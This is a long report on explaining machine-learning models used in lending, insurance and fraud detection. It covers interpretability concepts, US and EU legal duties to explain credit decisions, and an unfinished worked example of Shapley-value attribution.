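# Explaining and diagnosing AI models in financial decisions, and the limits of post-hoc explanation

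## Financial models and what it means to explain one

A financial model is a rule or program that uses facts about a customer, payment or portfolio to calculate a number that a firm acts on, such as a credit score, an insurance premium or the probability that a card payment is fraudulent. For decades, many of these rules were short enough for a loan officer to work through on paper. Firms now also use machine learning, in which a computer fits the rule to a large set of past cases, and the resulting model is often too large for anyone to follow from input to output. To find out why such a model produced a particular result, a firm applies a second method to the finished model, which gives what researchers call a post-hoc explanation. Refused applicants, bank staff, internal model testers and government supervisors all rely on these explanations, but they want to learn different things from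 them.

### The decisions at stake

Lending is the most familiar use of AI models in finance. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) describes banks that use machine learning to score applicants, value collateral, set interest rates and tailor loan offers. Insurers use it to assess risks, set premiums and handle claims. The Japanese group MS&AD, for example, estimates property damage with software from Tractable. Société Générale monitors card payments for fraud in real time. HSBC has a tool that flags possible money laundering. The bank estimates that it identifies two to four times as many suspicious activities as the previous system, with 60% fewer alerts.

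Regulators require a bank to hold capital, money that can absorb losses, in proportion to the risk of its loans. They let some banks calculate the amount with their own models, a use that customers never see. Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning for this, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, a body in Basel that advises financial supervisors. A fault in a capital model leaves the bank with too little capital, but customers are unlikely to complain because the fault doesn't deny anyone a loan.

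Models seldom make financial decisions alone. *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) summarises what thirteen banks told the European Central Bank about their practice that summer. In credit scoring, models mostly supported a human decision, though banks often automated decisions on small retail loans. In fraud detection, models raised alerts and investigators followed them up. The banks disagreed about what human involvement meant, and in some cases it meant only that an employee explained a credit decision to a customer who asked.

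AI is now widely used in finance, but the models behind loan refusals and fraud alerts are mostly of older types than generative AI, which produces text or code. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 UK firms that answered a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority used some form of AI. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems they reported, and operations and IT were the largest area of use. Among the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, no more than 9% expected to let AI agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes within a year.

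### From the scorecard to the language model

A scorecard assigns points to a handful of facts about an applicant, and the lender adds up the points. Suppose a lender gives 40 points for a clean payment record, 15 for a record with one missed payment, and further points for income and years in the same job. It approves anyone with at least 100 points. An applicant with one missed payment and a total of 85 can see that the missed payment lowered the score by 25 points, and that a clean record would have led to approval.

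Logistic regression, which *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) treats as the industry benchmark, works on the same principle with finer weights. It estimates the probability p that a borrower will default from the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is a fact about the borrower and each b is a weight that the computer fits to past loans. The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of default. If the weight on a missed payment is 0.7, one missed payment multiplies the odds by e^0.7, about two, whatever else is in the borrower's file. A borrower with a 5% chance of default moves to nearly 10%, and one with a 50% chance to about 67%. Anyone who has the weights can work out the effect of a change in advance. Some care is still necessary, because inputs overlap: the weight on income may shrink, or even change sign, once the model also contains savings.

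Gradient-boosted trees can't be read that way. A decision tree sorts borrowers by a series of comparisons (debt above 40% of income or not, account older than two years or not) and assigns a number to each final group. To build a boosted model, the computer fits one small tree, measures the errors that remain and fits another tree to those errors, often for hundreds of rounds. The model's output is the sum of the numbers a borrower gets from all the trees. In a model of 500 trees with four comparisons on every path, one application passes through 2,000 comparisons, and there are 8,000 final groups, each with its own number. A bank could print the whole model, but it would contain no single weight for card balance, because a high balance may raise the estimated risk in one tree, lower it in another and matter in a third only if the account is new.

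Tree-based models matter most for credit at present. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops mainly used tree-based models for both credit scoring and fraud detection, and used neural networks mainly for fraud detection. The sample is small, but the ten participants with AI credit scoring were about two thirds of all the large banks under ECB supervision that reported having it in production. Cometa, in *Fintech and traditional banks supervisory perspectives*, distinguishes traditional banks, which use scorecards and logistic regression, from fintech lenders, which use trees and neural networks. The ECB's sample suggests that this distinction has become less clear, since its banks often run the new models alongside the old ones.

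A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a non-linear function to it and passes the result on. The designers do not choose what the numbers in the middle layers represent, and no unit is labelled "ability to repay", for example. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that nobody can definitively attribute a deep network's output to particular combinations of inputs.

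Large language models, which are neural networks that predict the next fragment of text, are hard to explain partly because they have billions of weights. The program usually draws each fragment at random from the likely ones, so the same loan file can produce different answers on different days. Banks rarely build these models and may never learn what data the developer used. The models are also general-purpose, and for some uses a bank has no past cases with known answers to test against. A language model can give reasons for its answer on request, but those reasons may not match the computation that produced it. None of the banks in the ECB's workshops reported using generative AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. For credit scoring, they cited development time, cost and trustworthiness as reasons.

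A model can be hard to understand because it is complex or because its details are secret. If a vendor licenses a plain scorecard to a bank but withholds the points, the bank cannot interpret it. Disclosing the points would solve that problem completely, but disclosure would do very little to make the 500 trees easier to understand. Secrecy is common enough that 34% of respondents in the UK survey named limited transparency into external AI systems as a constraint on adopting them, DIGIT reports.

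### Explainability and interpretability

"Explainability" and "interpretability" are both used for what the larger models lack, but official bodies disagree on what each word means. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a person, such as why it recommended accepting an application. They define interpretability as the extent to which a person can understand the model's inner workings, and so how it reached that output. They note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does the reverse, using explainability for the how and interpretability for the why. Two buyers may therefore understand a vendor's promise of an "interpretable" model differently.

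Definitions of explainability also differ, mainly over who is supposed to understand. US regulatory agencies define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", without specifying an audience, although one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, has said elsewhere that bank personnel should reasonably understand the system. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) defines it as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. The OECD wants the people affected by an outcome to have easy-to-understand information about how the system arrived at it. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) refers to understandable, transparent and relevant insights into how a system makes decisions. A bank could therefore satisfy the US definition with technical documents that its customers couldn't follow, or satisfy the OECD's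 with a plain letter that would be useless to someone testing the model.

Most of the 13 banks told the ECB that they could explain in detail how their AI systems reached decisions. But the ECB also noted that the banks had no common understanding of what explainability meant in practice, and that some could name the risk drivers behind an output but could not explain the detailed process. A supervisor can conclude little from a bank's claim that it can explain its systems without knowing what the bank means by "explain".

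The FSI paper's usage is more useful for finance because it separates interpretability, which is a property of the model, from explanation, which a firm can attempt afterwards. A short scorecard is inherently interpretable because it is simple enough for a person to follow how the inputs become the output, and the relevant lines of the card explain any decision. The boosted trees are not interpretable, but a post-hoc method may still explain some of what they do. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues count decision trees as interpretable, along with generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. They also stress that models are often interpretable "to a certain extent", and cite work suggesting that people can take in only about seven rules or nodes. A single tree with thousands of branches is therefore too large for a person to follow, even though decision trees are classed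 as interpretable.

A model can be "readable" in two senses. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) distinguishes simulatability, where a person can reproduce the model's output from the inputs in reasonable time and with reasonable error, from decomposability, where each part of the model makes sense separately. A logistic regression with 200 inputs is decomposable because every weight has a meaning, but it is hardly simulatable, since no loan officer could calculate the score by hand in reasonable time.

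### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation concerns one output, such as the refusal of one mortgage. A global explanation describes how the model generally behaves across all applicants. Customers mostly need local explanations, while developers, model testers and regulators are more concerned with global ones. Several of the best-known post-hoc methods start from a single case. SHAP divides one output among the inputs, LIME fits a simple model that approximates the original for cases similar to one applicant's, and a counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the result.

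Overall explanations of a model and local explanations of its individual predictions cannot replace each other. Bracke, Datta and colleagues (2019) examined a machine-learning model of mortgage defaults in *Machine learning explainability in finance*, a Bank of England working paper. The main drivers overall included the size of the loan relative to the property's value and the current interest rate, as economists would expect. But the explanations varied so much between groups of loans that the researchers sorted them into clusters. A bank that gave every borrower the overall list would therefore be wrong about many individuals, even though the list was right on average. Similarly, a tester who reads fifty local explanations may miss a cluster that none of those fifty loans came from.

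### Five diagnostic questions

What counts as a good explanation depends on the audience. *Audience-Dependent Explanations for AI-Based Risk Management Tools*, a Swiss study, argues that the literature has not matched its many methods to what different people need. *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk* (Davis, Lo and colleagues, 2023) sorts those needs by stakeholder, including lenders, regulators and applicants. Sorting them by question is more useful for judging evidence, because the same person may ask several questions, and a method that answers one can fail to answer another.

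| Question | Who mostly asks it | Example from lending |
|---|---|---|
| Why was this decision made? | Customer, loan officer | Which facts in the file led to the refusal |
| What change would have altered it? | Customer, loan officer | Whether paying off a card would have been enough |
| Does the model rely on something it should not? | Validator, supervisor | Whether postcode stands in for ethnicity |
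| How will it behave on new kinds of case? | Validator, supervisor | What happens to scores if interest rates double |
| When it fails, which part caused the failure? | Investigator, validator | Whether the fault lay in the data, the model or the cut-off |

A validator tests a model and is independent enough of its developers to say if it does not work. An investigator, from inside or outside the firm, examines a model after something has gone wrong.

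Customers easily confuse the reason for a decision with a change that would have altered it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote an example of a counterfactual in which an applicant with an income of £30,000 would have got the loan with £45,000. This could be correct even if the applicant's income was ordinary among approved borrowers and the lender refused the loan because of two missed payments, which the extra £15,000 would have outweighed. Conversely, an applicant who is told that the reason was a bankruptcy three years ago can only wait. Lenders in some countries must by law give reasons, but a true reason may not be one the applicant can use.

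A model's reliance on an improper input may not be visible in any single decision. If a model uses postcode, each refusal can look sensible even though the refusals fall disproportionately on one ethnic group. A model may also depend on a field that staff fill in only after a borrower has fallen behind, so it appears very accurate on old records but is useless for new applicants. Customers may not complain about either fault, so someone has to check for both.

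New kinds of case pose a different problem because explanations come from a model's behaviour on inputs that somebody has tried. Crisanto and colleagues give the example of an insurer that underprices its policies because its pricing model relies on historical data and doesn't account for a new disease outbreak. A correct explanation of how the model priced last year's policies would have given the insurer little warning. For this reason, Bracke and colleagues ran simulations on data outside both the training and test sets, but they still concluded that notable uncertainties about the model remained.

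The model is only one possible cause of a failure. A credit decision depends on a credit bureau's record, code that converts the record into inputs, the model itself, a cut-off that managers chose, and perhaps an employee who can overrule the result. If the bureau has mixed up two people with the same name, an explanation that attributes the refusal to missed payments accurately describes the model's output, even though someone else missed those payments.

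### What counts as understanding

All five questions are requests for understanding, a term that research on explainable AI (XAI) has been slow to define, as *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) observes. Feeling that one understands a model is poor evidence of understanding it, because a plausible but false explanation can produce the same feeling. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) proposes defining understanding through human abilities, which can be tested. For a financial model, three abilities matter: predicting how the model will behave on new inputs, locating a fault, and knowing which change would fix it.

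The best-developed test of an explanation is whether it helps a person predict the model's behaviour. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and use two tasks that earlier researchers had outlined. In forward simulation, the person gets an input with an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the model's output for an altered version of the input. The second task resembles what a refused applicant faces when deciding whether to pay off a credit card and apply again.

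*ConSim* (2025) divides the procedure into three phases. The guesser, a human or in that study a language model, first gets a description of the task and a global explanation, then sees some cases with the outputs of the model being explained, and finally predicts its outputs for new cases. The score is the share of correct guesses, which can mislead in finance when taken alone. If a lender's model approves 90% of applicants, a guesser who always says "approve" scores 90% without understanding the model. It is therefore more informative to measure how much the explanation improves the score. Guessers must also predict the model's output rather than the borrower's behavior, since an experienced loan officer may correctly expect an applicant to default but still misjudge the score the model will give.

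*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) points out that such tests shift attention from faithfulness, meaning how far an explanation matches what the model computes, to usefulness. It also warns that a language model doing the guessing can do so without using the explanation. An explanation can be faithful without being useful. For example, a printout of all 8,000 groups in the boosted model is perfectly faithful, but nobody could predict a decision from it unaided.

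Validators and investigators also need more than the ability to predict a model's decisions. Someone could always predict correctly that a model will refuse applicants from a certain district without knowing whether the cause is the postcode field, a gap in the training data or a rule that managers added later. To test whether people can locate a fault, experimenters can plant one in a known place and see whether they find it. To test whether people can fix it, experimenters can make the change they propose and run the model again. Deleting the postcode field is the obvious fix for the refused district, but it may not change the decisions if the model can infer the district from an applicant's employer and rent.

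These abilities depend on both the person and the model, and a simple form does not guarantee them. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* asked people what a mathematical formula would output and how it would behave as one variable moved within a range. It counted their correct answers rather than assuming that short formulas are clear. A bank can ask its loan officers the same questions about a scorecard.

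## What supervisors and the law require firms to explain

Financial firms owe explanations mainly to supervisors and customers. Prudential supervisors, who try to keep banks and insurers solvent, expect a firm to understand the models it depends on. Consumer and data-protection laws entitle people to learn why a lender or insurer treated them as it did. These duties developed separately, often before firms used machine learning, and an explanation that satisfies one may not satisfy another.

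### US guidance on model risk

Model risk management is the set of policies and checks a firm uses to control harm from wrong or misused models. From 2011 the main American text on it was SR 11-7, a letter from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with new guidance, numbered SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites fifteen years of feedback from supervisors and industry, and advances in modelling.

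The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides validation into three parts. Conceptual soundness concerns whether a model's design, assumptions and data make sense for its purpose. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works when products, clients and markets change.

Complex models are harder to check against economic theory. A validator can check a logistic regression by reading its weights. For example, a missed payment should raise the estimated risk of default, so a negative weight would need to be justified. Gradient-boosted trees have no such weights. The agencies accept that, for some models, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than an evaluation of theory. They do not define interpretability measures, name any method such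 as SHAP or LIME, or state how accurate a measure must be.

Because of the "or" in that phrase, a bank could follow the guidance on conceptual soundness by benchmarking a model, without producing any post-hoc explanations. To benchmark a model, a validator runs a second model on the same cases and compares the results. If the boosted trees and an old scorecard rank applicants in nearly the same order, the bank has some reassurance, but it still doesn't know why the two disagree about a particular applicant.

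The new guidance does not use the word "explainability". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that a 2021 OCC handbook booklet told examiners to assess whether banks considered explainability when rating the risk of their models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinds that booklet, along with 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell identifies as one of the main changes. The definition now covers "complex" quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory, and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules without such a theory. A scorecard whose points come from a statistical fit to past loans probably still counts as a model, but a cut-off that managers chose by judgement may not, even though a badly chosen cut-off can lead a lender to refuse as many good borrowers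 as a bad score would.

The agencies write that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they add in a footnote that they may still act over legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to matter to smaller banks only if their models are unusually numerous or complex.

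Banks may still face questions about their models. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that SR 11-7 was legally a rule even though it was labeled guidance, and predicts that examiners will keep asking about models. In June 2026 Reuters reported that regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). The umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

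### The gap for generative AI

The April guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that uses a language model to assess loan files must use its general risk management to decide which controls are appropriate. The OCC (2026) promised in the accompanying news release that the three agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". It had not appeared by early December. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which run to 2 December, and *2026 News Releases* (2026), which run to 4 December, include a request for comment on third-party risk but none on model risk or AI.

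The OCC published a framework for its own examiners on 4 November. Its title, *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses the US government's new term for what it previously called artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) intends the framework mainly for generative and agentic systems, in uses that include credit decisions and fraud detection. It suggests that banks classify these systems by the consequences of failure and by how much authority people have given them. Under this approach, a simple agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. In the April guidance, by contrast, complexity adds to a model's risk.

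Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability as one of about nine factors that a bank could weigh in that classification. According to the law firm's summary, the OCC also warns that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain or a breach of the law harder to detect. But the framework creates no expectations for banks. It gives examiners topics to raise and sets no level of explanation that a language model must reach before a bank can use it to make loans.

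### Supervisors in other countries

Supervisors elsewhere have more to say about explainability, and their texts differ in force as well as content.

| Text | Firms it concerns | Status | Expectation about explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The UK's PRA, statement SS1/23 | Banks with permission to use their own models for capital | In effect since May 2024 | Poor explainability makes a model count as more complex |
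| Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), guideline E-23 | All federally regulated financial institutions | Final version of September 2025, effective 1 May 2027 | In the 2023 draft, validators check that the relevant people can understand the model |
| ECB, guide to internal models | Large euro-area banks that use their own models for capital | Revised July 2025; the ECB's reading of existing law | Machine-learning models must be adequately explainable and perform well enough to justify their complexity |
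| IAIS, application paper on AI | Insurers, through their national supervisors | Published July 2025; advice on existing principles | Insurers give meaningful explanations, adapted to the audience |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), guidelines on AI risk | All financial institutions in Singapore | Proposed November 2025; consultation ran to January 2026 | Controls on explainability in proportion to the risk of each use |

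Under the PRA's approach, a model gets a higher risk rating if it is complex and hard to explain, and firms must examine riskier models more often and more closely. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find this pattern across guidelines from several countries and call it somewhat ironic, since explainability becomes more relevant for the models that lack it. The rule is a sensible way to direct scrutiny, but it can't ensure that the extra scrutiny will produce an explanation.

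Regulators wanted banks to understand their capital models long before the ECB wrote its section on machine learning. When the Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, first prepared to let banks use their own models, it warned in 2001 that a "black box" that bank staff did not understand well would not inspire confidence. EU rules on these models require estimates to be "plausible and intuitive". But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that two Dutch authorities, De Nederlandsche Bank and the Authority for the Financial Markets, have pointed out that an AI model's results can seem counterintuitive and yet prove to be better estimates of credit risk. A validator who rejects every surprising pattern will therefore reject some that are real. Explanation tools can reveal a surprising pattern, but evidence about borrowers is needed to determine whether it is real or an error.

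The IAIS paper gives the most specific guidance on what a firm should do when it cannot adequately explain a model. Insurers could limit themselves to simple systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional calculations. Supervisors could allow a complex system if the insurer also uses a tool such as SHAP or LIME and recognises the tool's limits. If the risk is high or the tool is unreliable, the insurer could choose a simpler model. If the system still cannot be explained well enough, the paper's fallback is tighter data management and human oversight, and a system that meets unfamiliar conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a person.

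The same paper includes a sample explanation for a policyholder, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reproduce. It attributes 40% of the influence on a premium to driving history, 30% to the type of vehicle and 20% to location. A customer could easily understand this, but would not learn whether driving history had raised or lowered the premium, or compared with whom. The percentages also don't show how much the customer would save by moving or changing cars.

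Supervisors disagree most sharply about models that a firm buys. The American agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold code and data, but they still describe understanding the model's design and soundness as good practice. The 2011 guidance had allowed banks in this position to rely more on benchmarking and sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and observing the output). Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts validation based on the best available information. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and says that a firm must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. Read literally, that rule would prevent most firms from using a commercial language model.

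### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, passed in 1974, and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses credit or takes another adverse action, it must either give its specific reasons in this notice or tell the applicant of the right to request them within 60 days.

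Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for an adverse credit decision. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or to cite the lender's internal policies. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that a lender using a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

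The commentary is less demanding about content. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. But it must disclose a factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The aim is therefore an accurate list of causes, and the lender need not justify them or suggest a remedy.

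To pick the principal reasons from a score, a lender may find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. The commentary offers two averages for this comparison, that of people who only just passed and that of all applicants. For the refused applicant in the earlier scorecard example, who has 85 points against a cut-off of 100, we can suppose that the points and averages are as follows.

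| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 15 | 35 | 28 |
| Income | 40 | 37 | 42 |
| Years in the same job | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 85 | 102 | 115 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant falls short only on payment record, by 20 points. Compared with all applicants, the applicant falls short most on years in the same job, by 15 points, and by 13 on payment record. Both results are accurate, and the commentary allows both methods, along with any other that gives substantially similar results to either. Only the comparison group, or reference applicant, differs between the two. So even with a scorecard that anyone can read, the law permits two different main reasons for the same refusal.

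A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a bureau's credit score to disclose in the letter the score and the key factors that lowered it, generally no more than four. Those factors explain the bureau's model. Under the commentary to Regulation B, disclosing them does not satisfy the separate duty to give specific reasons for the lender's decision, which may have depended on the lender's own model, the applicant's debts or the size of the loan.

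The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, has applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that a lender can't escape the duty because its algorithm is too complicated or opaque. It also warned in a footnote that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. It revoked nearly 70 guidance documents that month, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*.

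The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) covers the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. A lender may not tick the nearest item if it doesn't reflect the true reason. If a model rejected an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. A lender that wants to cite the circular should first check the bureau's list of withdrawn guidance. Even if the circular has been withdrawn, the lender must still give specific reasons, because Congress wrote that requirement into the statute, and both the statute and Regulation B remain in force.

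### Automated decisions under EU data-protection law

In the EU, the same refusal falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a firm relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

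A lender might avoid both articles by having an employee follow the score and sign off on each decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The bureau told the applicant the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the bureau would owe applicants no explanation and the lender would lack the information to give one.

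Under the SCHUFA ruling, whether Article 22 applies depends on how people use a score in practice. In the ECB's workshops, most banks described their credit models as support for a human decision. A bank that describes its model this way may still fall under Article 22, depending on how often its staff depart from the score. Neither the bank's policy document nor an explanation of the model would show how often they do.

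In February 2025, the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract that would have cost ten euros a month, because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had found the customer's finances inadequate. The Court held that a person assessed this way can require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

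A firm cannot meet that test just by handing over a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step in the process, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not make it compulsory. If a firm believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or court, which then balances the interests in the individual case. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

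The word "actually" matters for complex models. A clear description of how credit scores usually work would not meet the test if the model had treated this customer differently. The Court requires the explanation to be both faithful and easy to understand, but does not suggest how a firm or an applicant could verify that it is faithful.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the firm that uses an AI system, rather than the company that built it. The right covers a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, if it has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. In finance, these systems assess individuals' creditworthiness, or assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. Fraud detection is exempt, and the Act does not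 list capital models or motor insurance as high-risk.

The person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions that aren't fully automated. An explanation of the model alone would not be enough, because the system's role includes what happened to its output afterwards, such as whether an employee could overrule it.

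It is unclear when applicants can start to rely on Article 86. The EU has postponed its main duties on high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission drafted the postponement for three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set the duties of the firms that make and use them. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that wording it kept its original start date of 2 August 2026. A lender could object that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, so an applicant cannot invoke Article 86 yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring. Courts will have to decide between these readings if someone brings a claim before December 2027.

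The dispute may have little practical effect on consumer loans, because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, entitles consumers to a clear explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment, including its logic and risks. It also entitles them to a review of the decision. Article 86 would matter more for life and health insurance, and for loans outside the directive.

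### Where one explanation cannot meet two demands

For the applicant with 85 points, these duties require different explanations. A validator could use the complete scorecard, with the data and statistical method behind it, but under the Court's ruling on Dun & Bradstreet, such a document would be unsuitable for the applicant. A letter from an American lender that listed "payment record" as the principal reason could satisfy Regulation B. It would have too little detail for a European applicant who wants to know how the lender used the data, and a validator would learn almost nothing from it.

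A counterfactual has the opposite problem. Suppose the lender correctly tells the applicant that 15 more points for income would have led to approval. This resembles what the Court said might suffice. But the applicant's income is above the average of those who just passed, so income was not a principal reason on that comparison, and a letter that mentioned only income would leave out the missed payment. In the United States, the lender would have failed to give its reason for refusal, even though the change it named would have led to approval.

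Firms also have to decide how much detail to disclose. A fraud team needs to know which features of a payment triggered an alert, but giving customers the same list could help criminals avoid detection. The AI Act reduces this conflict by exempting fraud detection from its list of high-risk uses. The GDPR has no such blanket exemption, so a bank that automatically blocks a customer may still have to give them meaningful information about why.

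### Questions that the rules leave out

Most rules on explanations to customers cover why a decision was made. No rule discussed here gives a refused applicant a general right to learn what change would have led to a different decision. Regulation B requires only the reasons for a refusal, while the Court of Justice accepts a statement of how different data would have changed the result as one form of explanation. Neither requires the lender to check whether the applicant could make the change, or to approve an applicant who makes it and reapplies after the lender has updated its model.

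The law bans firms from basing decisions on certain factors but doesn't require an explanation that would reveal when they do. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination on grounds that include race, sex and age, but the list of reasons given to one applicant, however accurate, cannot show that a model uses postcode as a proxy for race. In its non-binding principles on fairness, Singapore's regulator advises firms to offer channels for enquiries, appeals and reviews, which help customers who already suspect a problem.

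Prudential guidance deals best with how a model will behave on new kinds of case. The American agencies recommend testing a model on data from later periods and analysing it again when a bank extends it to a new use. Their guidance on finding which part caused a failure is much vaguer. If errors exceed a bank's limits, they suggest it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model, but they do not tell it to establish first whether the fault lay in the data, the model or the cut-off. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires EU firms to identify the root causes of information technology failures, but a model that runs as its programmers intended and misprices loans for a year would not obviously count as such a failure.

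The texts also assume that a firm can find out what its model did. A lender using a scorecard can accurately list the principal reasons for a decision by subtraction. If it uses 500 boosted trees, it needs an attribution method, and Regulation B contains no test of whether that method has found the factors the trees actually used. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used, because third parties had supplied the models. Those firms can all send letters that give reasons, but one cannot tell from the wording of the law how many of the reasons are correct.

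## How post-hoc explanation methods work

Boosted trees don't assign points that can be subtracted to explain a refusal, so a lender that wants reasons has to use software that changes some of the applicant's data, runs the model again and summarises how the output changes. SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations all work this way, but they change the data and summarise the results differently, so they can give different reasons for the same refusal.

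A very small model is enough to show why. It estimates the risk of default from two warning signs, low income and high debt.

| | Normal income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Normal debt | 5% | 10% |
| High debt | 15% | 50% |

The lender refuses anyone with a risk above 12%. The applicant in this example has both signs and a risk of 50%, so the lender refuses the loan.

Low income alone adds 5 points to the risk, and high debt alone adds 10. Together they add 45, and the extra 30 points appear only when the same person has both. Statisticians call this an interaction. Nothing in the model determines how many of those 30 points belong to income and how many to debt, so attributing the risk requires a rule for dividing them.

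### Dividing the risk with Shapley values

The usual rule for dividing a model's output among its inputs comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for sharing the gains of a joint effort among the players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied it to machine learning under the name SHAP, treating the model's inputs as the players and its output as the gain.

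The calculation starts with a reference applicant who has neither warning sign and changes one input at a time until the inputs match the refused applicant's. If income changes first, the risk rises from 5% to 10%, and the change in debt then raises it to 50%, so income gets 5 points and debt gets 40. If debt changes first, the risk rises from 5% to 15% and then to 50%, so debt gets 10 points and income gets 35. Shapley's rule averages the two orders, giving low income 20 points and high debt 25. These add up to the 45-point gap between the two applicants' risks.

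For n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

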